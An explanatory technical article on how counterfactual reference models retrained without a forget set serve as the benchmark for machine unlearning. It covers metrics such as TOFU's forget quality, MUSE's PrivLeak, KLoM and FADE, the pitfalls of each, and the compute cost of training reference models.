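# Counterfactual Reference Models as Ground Truth for Capability Removal

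## What is a counterfactual reference model?

A counterfactual reference model is a model trained in the same way as another model, on the same data minus one chosen part. Researchers use it to judge how well a developer has removed something from a trained model, such as a patient's record, the text of a novel, or knowledge of how to grow pathogens. The reference shows how the model would have behaved if it had never been trained on that material, and the removal succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves the same way. The practice comes from machine unlearning, a field that looks for ways to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model without the expense of retraining it.

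Papers also call the reference the retrained model, the retain-only model, the oracle or the gold standard. A few instead use "reference model" to mean the model before any removal.

### The definitions

The full training set D has two parts. The forget set F is the data whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set R = D \ F is everything else. Train is the whole training procedure, including the model's architecture, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Train(D) produces the original model and Train(R) produces the reference model. An unlearning method starts from the original model and turns it into an unlearned model, using less computation than retraining on R.

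Train(R) stands for a probability distribution over models, and any reference model that someone has trained is a single draw from it. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and feeds in the data in random order, and a number called the training seed fixes those choices. The same recipe gives slightly different weights with a different seed, as Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their account of a public unlearning competition. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) add in *Machine Unlearning* that training often runs on parallel threads that finish in no fixed order, which makes the result more random.

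The formal definitions therefore compare distributions. Let P_R be the distribution of models that Train(R) produces, and let P_U be the distribution that results from training on D and then unlearning F. In the version that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give, unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F,

P_U = P_R

and it is approximate, with tolerance τ, if

Dist(P_U, P_R) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. Several choices of Dist are reasonable. It may compare the models' weights, or it may compare their behaviour, meaning the outputs they give to some range of prompts; the best-known version, with two parameters ε and δ, borrows from the theory of privacy. The baseline stays the same whatever the choice: retraining on R. Researchers call this goal retrain equivalence.

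Exact unlearning is a property of a procedure, so establishing it requires knowing how the model was produced. Inspecting one finished model is not enough, because training on the same data can produce different weights, as Bourtoule and colleagues observe, and different data can produce the same weights.

### From deleted records to deleted knowledge

The standard predates large language models and was first applied to systems simple enough to meet it. In 2015, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* gave three reasons why someone might want a learning system to forget: privacy, security (attackers can slip bad examples into training data), and usability. As an example of the last, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a television show, and his phone then kept sending him news about it. Cao and Yang called unlearning complete if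 the system afterwards gave the same predictions as one retrained from scratch. They measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems agreed, even if both were wrong. Where training was random, they required only that the unlearned system match one of the systems that retraining could have produced.

Some of their systems could meet this target exactly. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, is essentially a table of counts of how many training examples with each label contain each feature. Forgetting an example means subtracting it from the counts and recomputing the probabilities, which produces a classifier identical to the retrained one. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

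Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) began working on data deletion after UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, emailed one of them to say that some participants had withdrawn their data. *Making AI Forget You* defines deletion as producing a model equal in distribution to one trained without the deleted data point. Every learning algorithm already supports deletion in this sense, because one can always retrain, so the difficulty is doing it with less computation than retraining.

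Later in 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues required the same equality of distributions and achieved it for neural networks by structuring the training in advance. They split the data into shards, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' predictions by vote. When someone asks for deletion, only the model whose shard held the data needs retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues set aside one of Cao and Yang's uses, removing an attacker's examples, because they considered the guarantee much stricter than necessary when the aim is only to restore lost accuracy. Retrain equivalence suited people with a right to have their data removed, but it did not obviously suit every other reason for removing data.

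*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes how people came to want to erase copyrighted text, toxic content and dangerous capabilities as well, sometimes with only a handful of examples of what to remove. A few examples aren't enough for the definition, because R can't be determined without a list of what belongs to F, and the model is supposed to be retrained on R.

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early attempt to remove a whole body of knowledge from a language model, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama model to forget the Harry Potter books and published its answers from before and after. Asked who Harry Potter is, the original model described the protagonist of J. K. Rowling's novels, while the fine-tuned model described a British actor, writer and director. Comparing these answers cannot show whether a model never trained on the books would give an answer similar to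 the fine-tuned model's.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) obtained reference models by using invented data. They had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on all of this material. They fine-tuned other copies on only the retain set, which left out 1, 5 or 10 per cent of it. These copies serve as references for the fine-tuning stage because the models could not have learned facts about invented authors in earlier training. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, starting from base models that had not trained on them.

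Most work on hazardous capabilities has not used a retrained model for comparison. WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, scores a method by how far the model's accuracy falls. Yoon and colleagues would prefer that such work stop using the word "unlearning".

### Why zero is the wrong target

A model that never learned some material can still score above zero on a test of it, so the lowest possible score is the wrong target for making a model forget it.

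On a hypothetical test of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about the contents of F, the original model gets 95 right. The reference model, which was not trained on F, gets 30. It gets seven right because those answers also appear in R, and about 23 more by guessing on the other 93. After an unlearning method is applied, the original model's score falls to 0.

Under retrain equivalence, a score of 0 misses the reference by 30 points, though it would be perfect if lower were better. The original model missed by 65 in the other direction, so the method has brought the score closer to the reference, but a score of 33 would have been much closer. The zero is also suspicious, because random guessing would get all 100 questions wrong only about three times in ten trillion attempts. So either the unlearned model has stopped answering properly, through refusals or gibberish, or something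 in it is steering away from the right options, which requires some trace of what those options are. It has also lost the seven answers that R would have taught it. A score of 0 is enough to show failure, but a score of 30 would not prove success, since two models can reach the same total by getting different questions right and the definition covers much more than one test.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to make small image-recognition networks forget 100 pictures from a single class. Networks retrained without those pictures got only 15.3 per cent of them wrong in a collection of celebrity faces, and 19.3 per cent in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The remaining pictures of the class had taught the networks enough to recognise most of the missing ones. Deleting the class from the network's output layer gave 100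 per cent error, far above the error of the retrained networks. Liu argues that, because models generalise, a model should still do well on a forgotten example that nearly duplicates something in the retain set or falls between several retained examples.

The way language models are scored adds another reason. Maini and colleagues use ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B could have known nothing about the invented authors before fine-tuning, yet it scored 0.36 out of 1 on questions about them, compared with 0.98 afterwards. The first score was probably this high partly because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. For example, a sentence that gives an author's genre as romance differs by only a word or two from one that gives it as historical fiction. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*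 (2024) therefore takes the retrained model's ROUGE score on the forget set as the target for this benchmark.

Results from Lee and colleagues' benchmark closely match the invented example. On questions about the forgotten news articles, the original model scored 63.9 and the retrained model 33.1. A model trained with gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the forgotten text less likely, scored 0.0. Its score on the retained articles also fell, from about 55 to 0. Gradient ascent had wrecked the model, but a reader who looked only at the forget set would have ranked the method first.

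Overshooting can also reveal what the unlearning was meant to hide. Lee and colleagues explain this using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The loss on forgotten text is too low after under-unlearning and abnormally high after over-unlearning, and an outsider who notices either can infer that the text was once in the training data. Golatkar and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to erase images by retraining a network on random labels. The network's confidence on those images clustered around chance level, unlike that of a network that had never seen them, so the attempt risked making the images more conspicuous. They call this the Streisand effect. Lee and colleagues do not apply this reasoning to their own knowledge score, however, and treat lower scores as better even below the level of the retrained model.

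### Influence, capability and safety

The model that scored zero fails by only one standard. A company that wanted its product never to answer those 100 questions might be happy with it. People who disagree over whether a removal "worked" are often asking different questions: whether the data's influence is gone, whether the capability is gone, or whether the model is safe.

Retrain equivalence concerns the influence of F on a model. The reference model has none by construction, whatever it can or cannot do, and an unlearned model also counts as free of F if its distribution matches the reference's. Matching on a few scores is weaker evidence. When Golatkar and colleagues tried to remove one celebrity entirely, a version of gradient ascent produced networks with the same error rates as retrained ones on the forgotten faces, the retained faces and the test set. But with further training on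 the forgotten faces, these networks relearned them very quickly, which suggests that much of the information had stayed in the weights.

A reference model trained without F may still have the capability that unlearning is meant to remove. In the face experiments, a network retrained without any pictures of a celebrity got every one of that person's pictures wrong. When 100 of them were left out, the retrained network still recognised about 85 per cent of the missing pictures. F had no influence on either network, but only the first could not recognise the person. Yoon and colleagues accept that unlearning should therefore preserve a capability if the reference has it and remove it if the reference lacks it, however useful it was.

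Safety depends on what happens when people use the model. Reliable refusals or an output filter may be enough, without removing anything from the weights. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this is often the case when the aim is only to control what the model discloses. Retrain equivalence also gives less protection than one might expect. Ginart and colleagues note that even an algorithm that published its entire dataset could satisfy their definition of deletion, as long as the dataset no longer contained the deleted record. Missing data can also cause harm, because a model without the relevant evidence may produce plausible falsehoods. For example, a medical assistant that had unlearned everything about a drug could match its reference perfectly and still tell a patient the wrong dose.

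## How is distance from the reference measured?

Retrain equivalence compares two distributions over models, and nobody can directly compute the distance between them for models with millions or billions of weights. Comparing the weights of one unlearned model with those of one reference model doesn't help much, since even two reference models have different weights. Researchers therefore choose some outputs, such as answers to questions about the forget set, and measure how far the two models differ on those. Depending on the measure they choose, the same unlearned model can look close to its reference or far from it.

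### Gaps between scores

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap:

gap = | accuracy of the unlearned model on F − accuracy of the reference model on F |

The ideal gap is 0. Some researchers compute the same gap on the retain set and on fresh test data, and average the three.

In 2023, Triantafillou and colleagues ran a public competition at the NeurIPS conference using a network that predicts a person's age group from a photograph. The forget set held all the photographs of certain people, about 2 per cent of the training images. Reference networks classified 85.6 per cent of those photographs correctly. A network that was only trained a little longer on the retain set, in the hope that it would lose what it had learned from the forget set, still classified 93.6 per cent correctly, 8 points above the reference. The accuracy gap is enough to detect a failure like this, but several other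 methods had similar gaps and very different results on the organisers' own, finer measure.

One reason is that equal totals can hide different answers, as on the multiple-choice test described earlier. Out of 100 photographs, if the reference correctly classifies numbers 1 to 85 and the unlearned network numbers 16 to 100, the accuracy gap is 0, but they disagree on 30 photographs. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, list this among the common pitfalls of unlearning evaluations. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a network barely sure of the right label counts the same as one certain of it.

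### A p-value in place of a distance

Maini and colleagues wanted TOFU to detect facts that a model no longer states but still favours over false alternatives. For each question q about an invented author, they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer, plus five answers that keep the same sentence pattern but get the facts wrong. They then compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = [average over the five wrong answers of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length)] ÷ P(paraphrased right answer | q)^(1/length)

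Here P(a | q) is the probability the model assigns to answer a after question q. Length is the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model processes. The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers aren't penalized for their length. If the typical probability is 0.8 for the right answer and 0.2 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25. A model that cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones gives them all similar probabilities, so its ratio is near 1.

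Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording in the training data. They use a ratio because two reference models with different training seeds can give different raw probabilities to the same answer.

Each model yields one ratio per question. Let G_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and let G_R(x) be the same share for the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same distribution, uses the largest difference between these two curves:

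D = maximum over x of | G_U(x) − G_R(x) |

If 70 per cent of one model's ratios are below 0.9 and only 50 per cent of the other's are, D is at least 0.2. D ranges from 0 to 1 and behaves like a distance. But TOFU's score for forgetting, called forget quality, is the test's p-value rather than D. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both lists of ratios came from the same distribution. Later papers usually report its base-10 logarithm, so the best possible score is 0 and a p-value of 0.01 scores −2.

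A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the gap. Solving the formula that Maini and colleagues give for p, with n questions per model, yields approximately

p = 2 exp(−nD²)

The same gap of D = 0.2 gives a very different forget quality on each of TOFU's three forget sets:

| Forget set | Questions (n) | p-value | log10 p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | 0.40 | −0.4 |
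| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | 0.0007 | −3.2 |
| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | 0.0000002 | −6.6 |

The unlearned model is equally far from the reference on the smallest and largest forget sets, but at the usual threshold of 0.05 it passes easily on the smallest and fails by a wide margin on the largest. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes. A high value on the 1 per cent set may only mean that 40 questions are too few to reveal a difference.

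The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. Maini and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on all 200 authors with a reference model, using questions about the 20 authors the reference lacked, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. By the formula, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.33. The same gap on 40 questions would give a p-value of about 0.03, so a model that had forgotten nothing would only just fail the test. With enough questions, though, even the harmless differences between two reference models with different seeds would produce a tiny p-value.

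Forget quality also has flaws that more questions would not fix. The test pools the ratios, so D can be 0 even if the two models give the right answer a higher probability on entirely different questions. Maini and colleagues also warn about models that output gibberish. Such a model may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, and its truth ratios can then match those of a model that never learned the facts. They therefore report forget quality alongside a score for model utility, the harmonic mean of nine results on questions about the retained authors, real authors and the world. A harmonic mean is low if any one result is near zero, so it exposes a badly damaged model.

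In TOFU's own experiments, none of four simple unlearning methods reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 1 per cent forget set. On the larger sets, the models with high forget quality had become unusable. Readers can detect this only if they check model utility as well as forget quality, and measuring forget quality requires the reference model. Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that use TOFU without its reference model and count any failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting.

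### Traces of the forgotten text

The MUSE benchmark approaches the problem through privacy. It uses a membership inference attack, which is a method of guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The attack, called Min-K% Prob, is based on the tokens in the text to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer tokens with very low probabilities.

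They apply the attack to forgotten texts and to held-out texts, which come from the same source but were never in the training data. The result is an AUC (area under the curve), a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well the attack separates the two groups. At 0.5 it does no better than chance. The benchmark's privacy score compares the unlearned model's AUC with that of the retrained model:

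PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference model) ÷ AUC of reference model

The best value is 0. A large negative value indicates under-unlearning and a large positive one over-unlearning. These signs imply that the AUC is the probability that a random forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one.

Lee and colleagues compare the AUC with a retrained model's, instead of assuming that the ideal is 0.5, because the two groups of texts may differ for reasons unrelated to training. If the forgotten articles are written in plainer language, for example, they'll score as more familiar than the held-out ones even on a model that never trained on them. The right target is then the reference model's AUC.

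Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested avoided severe leakage. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a fast unlearning method, still uses this score, multiplied by 100. It reports −3.80 for its own method on the news articles and more than 100 for two older methods. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, a score above 100 is possible only if the reference model's AUC is below 0.5, so here the correction for differences between the texts does affect the score.

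Small differences in PrivLeak are less reliable. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation texts and can vary a lot between random samples. An AUC also summarizes one attack's success, so two models can have the same AUC while assigning quite different probabilities to the texts. A model so badly damaged that it assigned every token the same probability would have an AUC of 0.5, and would get a nearly perfect PrivLeak score whenever the reference's AUC was also close to 0.5.

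PrivLeak is the only one of MUSE's measures of forgetting that uses the reference to set the target. To measure verbatim memorisation, Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a forgotten text and compute how much its continuation overlaps with the real continuation. Yoon and colleagues object that MUSE treats lower overlap and knowledge scores as better, without comparing them with the retrained model's scores. A paper can therefore report strong results on MUSE that are weak evidence of retrain equivalence.

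### Comparing populations of models

Forget quality and PrivLeak usually compare one unlearned model with one reference model, so part of any difference may come from the choice of random seed in training. Training many models of each kind matches the definition more closely, since the definition concerns distributions over models.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, do this for image classifiers with a measure called KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins. A margin measures how strongly a network favours the correct label over the others. The procedure has four steps:

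1. Train 100 reference models on R, each with a different seed.
2. Train 100 models on D and apply the unlearning method to each of them.
3. For a given image x, record the margin of every model, which gives 100 numbers for each group.
4. Sort each group's margins into 20 bins and compute the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

If r_b is the share of reference models whose margin falls in bin b, and u_b is the share of unlearned models, then

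KLoM(x) = sum over b of r_b × log(r_b / u_b)

A KLoM of 0 means that the two histograms are identical. Where one group has no models in a bin and the other has some, Georgiev and colleagues replace the empty share with 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. This caps KLoM at log(1/0.00001), or about 11.5. It reaches that value if all the reference models are in one bin and all the unlearned models are in another, whether the bins are neighbours or far apart.

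Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set, and report the average and the 95th percentile for each. The 95th percentile exposes methods that work for most images but fail badly on a few. Such failures are common because different images need different amounts of forgetting. With SCRUB, a well-known method, the model's behaviour on many forget-set images approached the reference's at different times, then overshot it as unlearning continued. They also found that earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model alone.

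Using a reference also lets KLoM detect models that unlearning has damaged. An older test, U-LiRA, measures whether an attacker can use the unlearned model's output to tell an unlearned example from one that the model never trained on. A classifier that gives the same output for everything gets a perfect score, because its output doesn't help the attacker distinguish the two. Georgiev and colleagues show that, in practice, gradient ascent turned up too far can give a network a nearly perfect U-LiRA score despite a 20 per cent drop in validation accuracy. KLoM would detect this damage because reference models don't behave that way.

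The NeurIPS competition also used large groups of models, but estimated the privacy-style parameter ε. Under that definition, for any set S of possible models,

Pr[reference model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.5, no outcome is more than about 1.65 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. If both are 0, the two procedures are equivalent.

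To estimate ε, Triantafillou and colleagues take one forgotten photograph at a time and collect the confidence that 512 unlearned networks and 512 retrained ones assign to the correct age group. An attacker sees one of these values and guesses which kind of network produced it. The attacker might use a single threshold, such as guessing "unlearned" for every value above 0.9, or a pair of thresholds, with one guess for values between them and the other for values outside. Pairs are necessary because the values for one kind of network sometimes cluster in the middle of the range for the other.

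Each rule has a false positive rate (FPR), the share of unlearned networks that it labels as retrained, and a false negative rate (FNR), the share of retrained networks that it labels as unlearned. The estimate is

ε = the larger of log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR] and log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR]

When δ is close to 0, an attacker whose false positive and false negative rates are both 50 per cent gives an ε of 0, and one whose rates are both 10 per cent gives log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Triantafillou and colleagues try many thresholds and keep the largest ε, on the principle that unlearning should withstand the strongest attack.

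They then convert each photograph's ε into points, which halve every time ε rises by another 0.5, and average the points over the forget set to get a forgetting score. The final score is the forgetting score multiplied by the unlearned networks' accuracy on the retain set and on the test set, each divided by the retrained networks' accuracy on the same set. These accuracy ratios greatly lowered the final score of the method with the best forgetting score. That method had reset 99 per cent of the weights in most of the network's layers before retraining briefly.

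The estimate may be too low, because a stronger attack might separate networks that simple thresholds can't. Selecting the best threshold on the same networks used to evaluate it pushes the estimate up, although rankings stayed the same when the organisers used separate samples. With 512 networks on each side, the smallest error rate above zero is 1 in 512, so no finite estimate can exceed about 6.2. If a rule makes no errors, the organisers set ε to infinity.

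Several leading entries beat the existing methods the organisers compared them with, though the entrants had spent almost three months tuning their methods to this score. In one analysis, some photographs had a high ε under all twelve methods, so a good average does not mean a method has removed everyone's data equally well.

### Scoring each model's answers under the other

KLoM and the competition's ε rely on classifiers, which produce one label per image. A language model can give many answers to the same question, and a benchmark that checks only a few may miss the rest. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such benchmarks have made unlearning look more successful than it is. It proposes an alternative, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), which uses answers that the models themselves generate.

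For a question c, let p_R(x | c) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer x, and p_U(x | c) the probability that the unlearned model gives to it. Then

FADE = average of log[p_R(x | c) / p_U(x | c)] over answers x from the reference model
+ average of log[p_U(x | c) / p_R(x | c)] over answers x from the unlearned model

In practice, Cho and colleagues draw 100 answers per question from each model, compute the probability of each answer under both models, and add the absolute values of the two averages. The result has no upper limit and is near 0 if each model assigns the other's answers about the same probability as its own.

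One of TOFU's questions is about the profession of an invented author's father. For a reference model that had not trained on this author, the most likely answer was that he is a professional videographer, with a probability of about 30 per cent. Two reference models with other seeds gave that answer probabilities of about 6 per cent and 0.2 per cent. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from the forgotten answers, the probability was about 1 in 80 billion. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the first reference model's probability and the NPO model's is about 24, compared with 1.6 and 5.2 for the other two reference models. The comparison can also start from the unlearned model's answer. A model trained to prefer refusals answered that its understanding didn't cover the subject, and the reference model gave that answer an extremely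 low probability.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for five passes over all of TOFU. Cho and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and compared the results with reference models fine-tuned only on the corresponding retain sets. Because reference models also differ from each other, they trained references with three seeds and used the FADE between them as a realistic target.

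None of the methods came close to that target, and two levelled off far from it. FADE rose during unlearning with gradient ascent and with a variant that also trains on retained examples. Measured by forget quality, however, most methods improved significantly, and one looked nearly ideal on the 10 per cent set.

The most striking disagreement came from gradient ascent on the 1 per cent set. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 after unlearning, but the model still reproduced, word for word, answers it was meant to forget, including the professions of one author's parents. The improvement arose because TOFU scores a paraphrase of each answer, and the unlearned model gave the paraphrases probabilities similar to the reference model's. It still gave the original wording a high probability. When Cho and colleagues scored the original answers instead, forget quality fell to −31.05.

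This is a serious failure, but partly one of interpretation. A forget quality of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, below the threshold of 0.05, so the test still rejected the idea that the two models were alike. The improvement shows progress only if the p-value is treated as a distance. The −31.05 is also hard to reconcile with the test as TOFU defines it. With 40 questions per model, even an exact Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't go below about −22.7, the value it gives when the two lists of ratios don't overlap. The direction of the change fits the model's verbatim answers, but its size is not very reliable.

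Cho and colleagues also tested image generators, using a collection of pictures in 50 artistic styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the whole collection, applied four methods to make it forget Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, and measured FADE against reference models that had not trained on those styles:

| Model compared with the reference | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reference model, different seed | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
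| Original model, before unlearning | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| After EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| After ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| After SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| After SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |

Every method moved the model further from the reference than it was at the start. Yet EDiff and ESD scored between 98 and 100 per cent on the collection's usual measure, the share of pictures that a classifier doesn't recognise as the forgotten style. The results differ because, when prompted for Van Gogh, EDiff and ESD produced pictures with hardly any style, while reference models produced pictures in a wrong but consistent style. The missing style reveals the removal, which is another example of the Streisand effect.

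A model can be further from the reference without retaining more of the forgotten material. The original language model gives the right answers, but it gives them in sensible sentences, as the reference does. After gradient ascent on the 10 per cent set, the model answered the question about the father's profession by repeating the word "narratives". The reference assigns that output a far lower probability than a true answer, so FADE is enormous, even though the output discloses nothing about the author. FADE combines leftover knowledge, damage and unusual refusals, and they can only be told apart by reading the outputs. It is also higher for a model that says it doesn't know the profession when the reference would make one up, though many users would prefer the admission.

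Averaging can also hide rare leaks, which may be the only answers that matter when the secret is a dangerous recipe or a private address. Suppose an unlearned model outputs a secret once in 1,000 answers, and the reference would almost never produce it, so that the log ratio for that answer is 40. The leak adds only 0.04 to the exact value of FADE, and a sample of 100 answers would miss it about nine times in ten.

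The image results depend on further assumptions. Calculating the exact probability of a picture under a diffusion model takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues estimate it from how well each model removes noise from the picture. This assumes that the estimate is off by a similar amount for both models, which is less likely when unlearning has badly damaged one of them. The reference models also lacked all three painters, while each unlearned model was supposed to forget only one, so the references differed slightly from the models that retraining on R would have produced. Cho and colleagues expect methods developed with FADE to resist attempts to recover forgotten material, but they did not test this.

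### Access and blind spots

None of these measures requires a look at the weights, unlike comparisons of the models' internal representations. They differ in how many models they need and in what those models have to reveal:

| Measure | Models needed | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | One unlearned, one reference | Answers | Differences on single examples that cancel out; confidence |
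| Forget quality (Maini and colleagues) | One of each | Probabilities of chosen answers | Knowledge tied to other wordings; gibberish; real gaps on small forget sets |
| PrivLeak (Lee and colleagues) | One of each | Token probabilities, plus comparable held-out text | Differences that leave the attack's success unchanged; gibberish |
| KLoM (Georgiev and colleagues) | 100 of each | Margins on chosen inputs | Behaviour on other inputs; how large a difference is beyond the cap |
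| Competition's ε (Triantafillou and colleagues) | 512 of each | Confidence in the correct label | Differences that simple thresholds can't detect; behaviour outside the forget set |
| FADE (Cho and colleagues) | One of each, plus extra references for a baseline | Sampled answers and their probabilities under both models | Rare leaks; prompts outside the test; whether a gap comes from knowledge or damage |

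All six need a reference model, which usually only the developer can train. Naderloui and colleagues therefore separate two questions that many evaluations merge. The privacy question is whether an outsider who can query only the final model can tell that it has unlearned a particular example. The efficacy question is whether an evaluator with access to both an unlearned model and a retrained one can tell their outputs apart. They show that querying the unlearned model alone can't settle the efficacy question.

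Their own attacks target the examples most vulnerable to exposure instead of a random selection. Against a method based on gradient ascent, the attacks identified up to 54 per cent of targeted seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the others. Attacks that averaged over all examples had consistently underestimated the leakage. The choice of examples can therefore affect the conclusion as much as the choice of measure, so a developer who reports a small distance from the reference should also report which examples were used to measure it.

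## What does a reference cost, and what replaces it?

Training a reference model takes about as much compute as training the original model, because the retain set is usually almost the entire training set. This is a small amount when the forget set enters during a short fine-tuning stage. But if the forget set is part of the pretraining text, training a reference requires repeating pretraining, the long first stage of training that takes the most compute.

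### From ten minutes to 10²⁸ operations

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, the size of the models in one experiment on dangerous biology text, this gives

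6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

KLoM needs 100 reference models, which take 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Every new forget set requires another 100, because it leaves a different retain set. The 100 original models can be reused for every forget set, so testing ten forget sets takes 1,100 training runs, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

AI companies usually keep secret how much computation they used to train their largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A commenter on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026)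 pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have taken more.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 4,400 times as much computation as the run for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A company that can afford the larger run could train 100 references of the smaller size with about 2 per cent as much computation. But a single full-size reference would double the computation needed, and 100 of them would take as much as 20 runs of Grok 4.

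At the other extreme, *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU took roughly ten minutes. This short training time probably helps explain why so much of the evidence on unlearning comes from fine-tuned models.

| Training run | One reference | 100 references |
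|---|---|---|
| 1B Llama, fine-tuned on TOFU | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| 6.9B parameters, 550B tokens | 2.3 × 10²² operations | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Frontier model at 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁸ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Retrain equivalence can be an impractical standard for large models, because retraining takes so much computation and a developer may no longer have the original training pipeline or a detailed record of the data. Yoon and colleagues argue that even when retrain equivalence is out of reach, it is still a different goal from non-disclosure, so checking whether a model discloses the target material isn't enough to establish it. They don't expect researchers to retrain a frontier model for every paper. They ask them either to use the strongest substitute available and state what it does not approximate, or to claim only that the model no longer discloses something.

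### A shared set of references

Researchers can also share references. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released *Hubble*, a public suite of language models for studying memorisation. The standard models are trained on a large collection of English web text, and the perturbed models are trained on the same text in nearly the same order, with extra passages inserted between documents. The eight core models cover every combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and variant (standard or perturbed).

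The extra passages include excerpts from books, short biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. Wei and colleagues chose at random how many times each would appear, from 0 to 256. They also removed from the web text 7,540 documents that matched the passages, so that the standard models would not be trained on the passages. The insertions make up 0.016 per cent of the larger collection.

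The whole suite took about 200,000 A100 chip-hours. By the rule of thumb, training one 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens accounts for about 30 per cent of the suite's operations. That suggests roughly 60,000 chip-hours, or six weeks on the project's cluster of 64 chips. Training 100 references of that size on that cluster would take about 11 years.

Wei and colleagues used the largest perturbed model to test three unlearning methods. RMU and RR scramble the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten, while SatImp adjusts how strongly training suppresses different parts of it. The forget set was half of the passages that appeared 256 times, and the model was supposed to keep the other half, which came from the same sources. For book passages, they measured the probability the model assigned to the text. For biographies, they gave the model most of a person's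 details and tested whether it could pick the right continuation.

None of the three methods reached the target. All of them moved the model towards the standard one on the forgotten passages, but also made it worse on the passages it should have kept and on other test material. SatImp came closest. Using the kept passages as the retain set, instead of general Wikipedia text, did not change the overall pattern, and RMU and RR did worse. The methods seem to have made the model worse at a whole kind of text, when the task was to remove particular examples of it.

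The correct reference would be a model trained on the kept half of the passages but not on the forgotten half. The suite has no such model, because the standard model saw neither half. Wei and colleagues therefore built their target from the standard model's scores on the forget set and the perturbed model's scores on everything else. This target leaves out anything that the kept passages would have taught a model about the forgotten ones. For example, the biographies all follow one template, so a model that had seen half of them many times might complete the others better than the standard model does. The perturbed model's scores on biographies it never saw would account for this, since those biographies were chosen at random.

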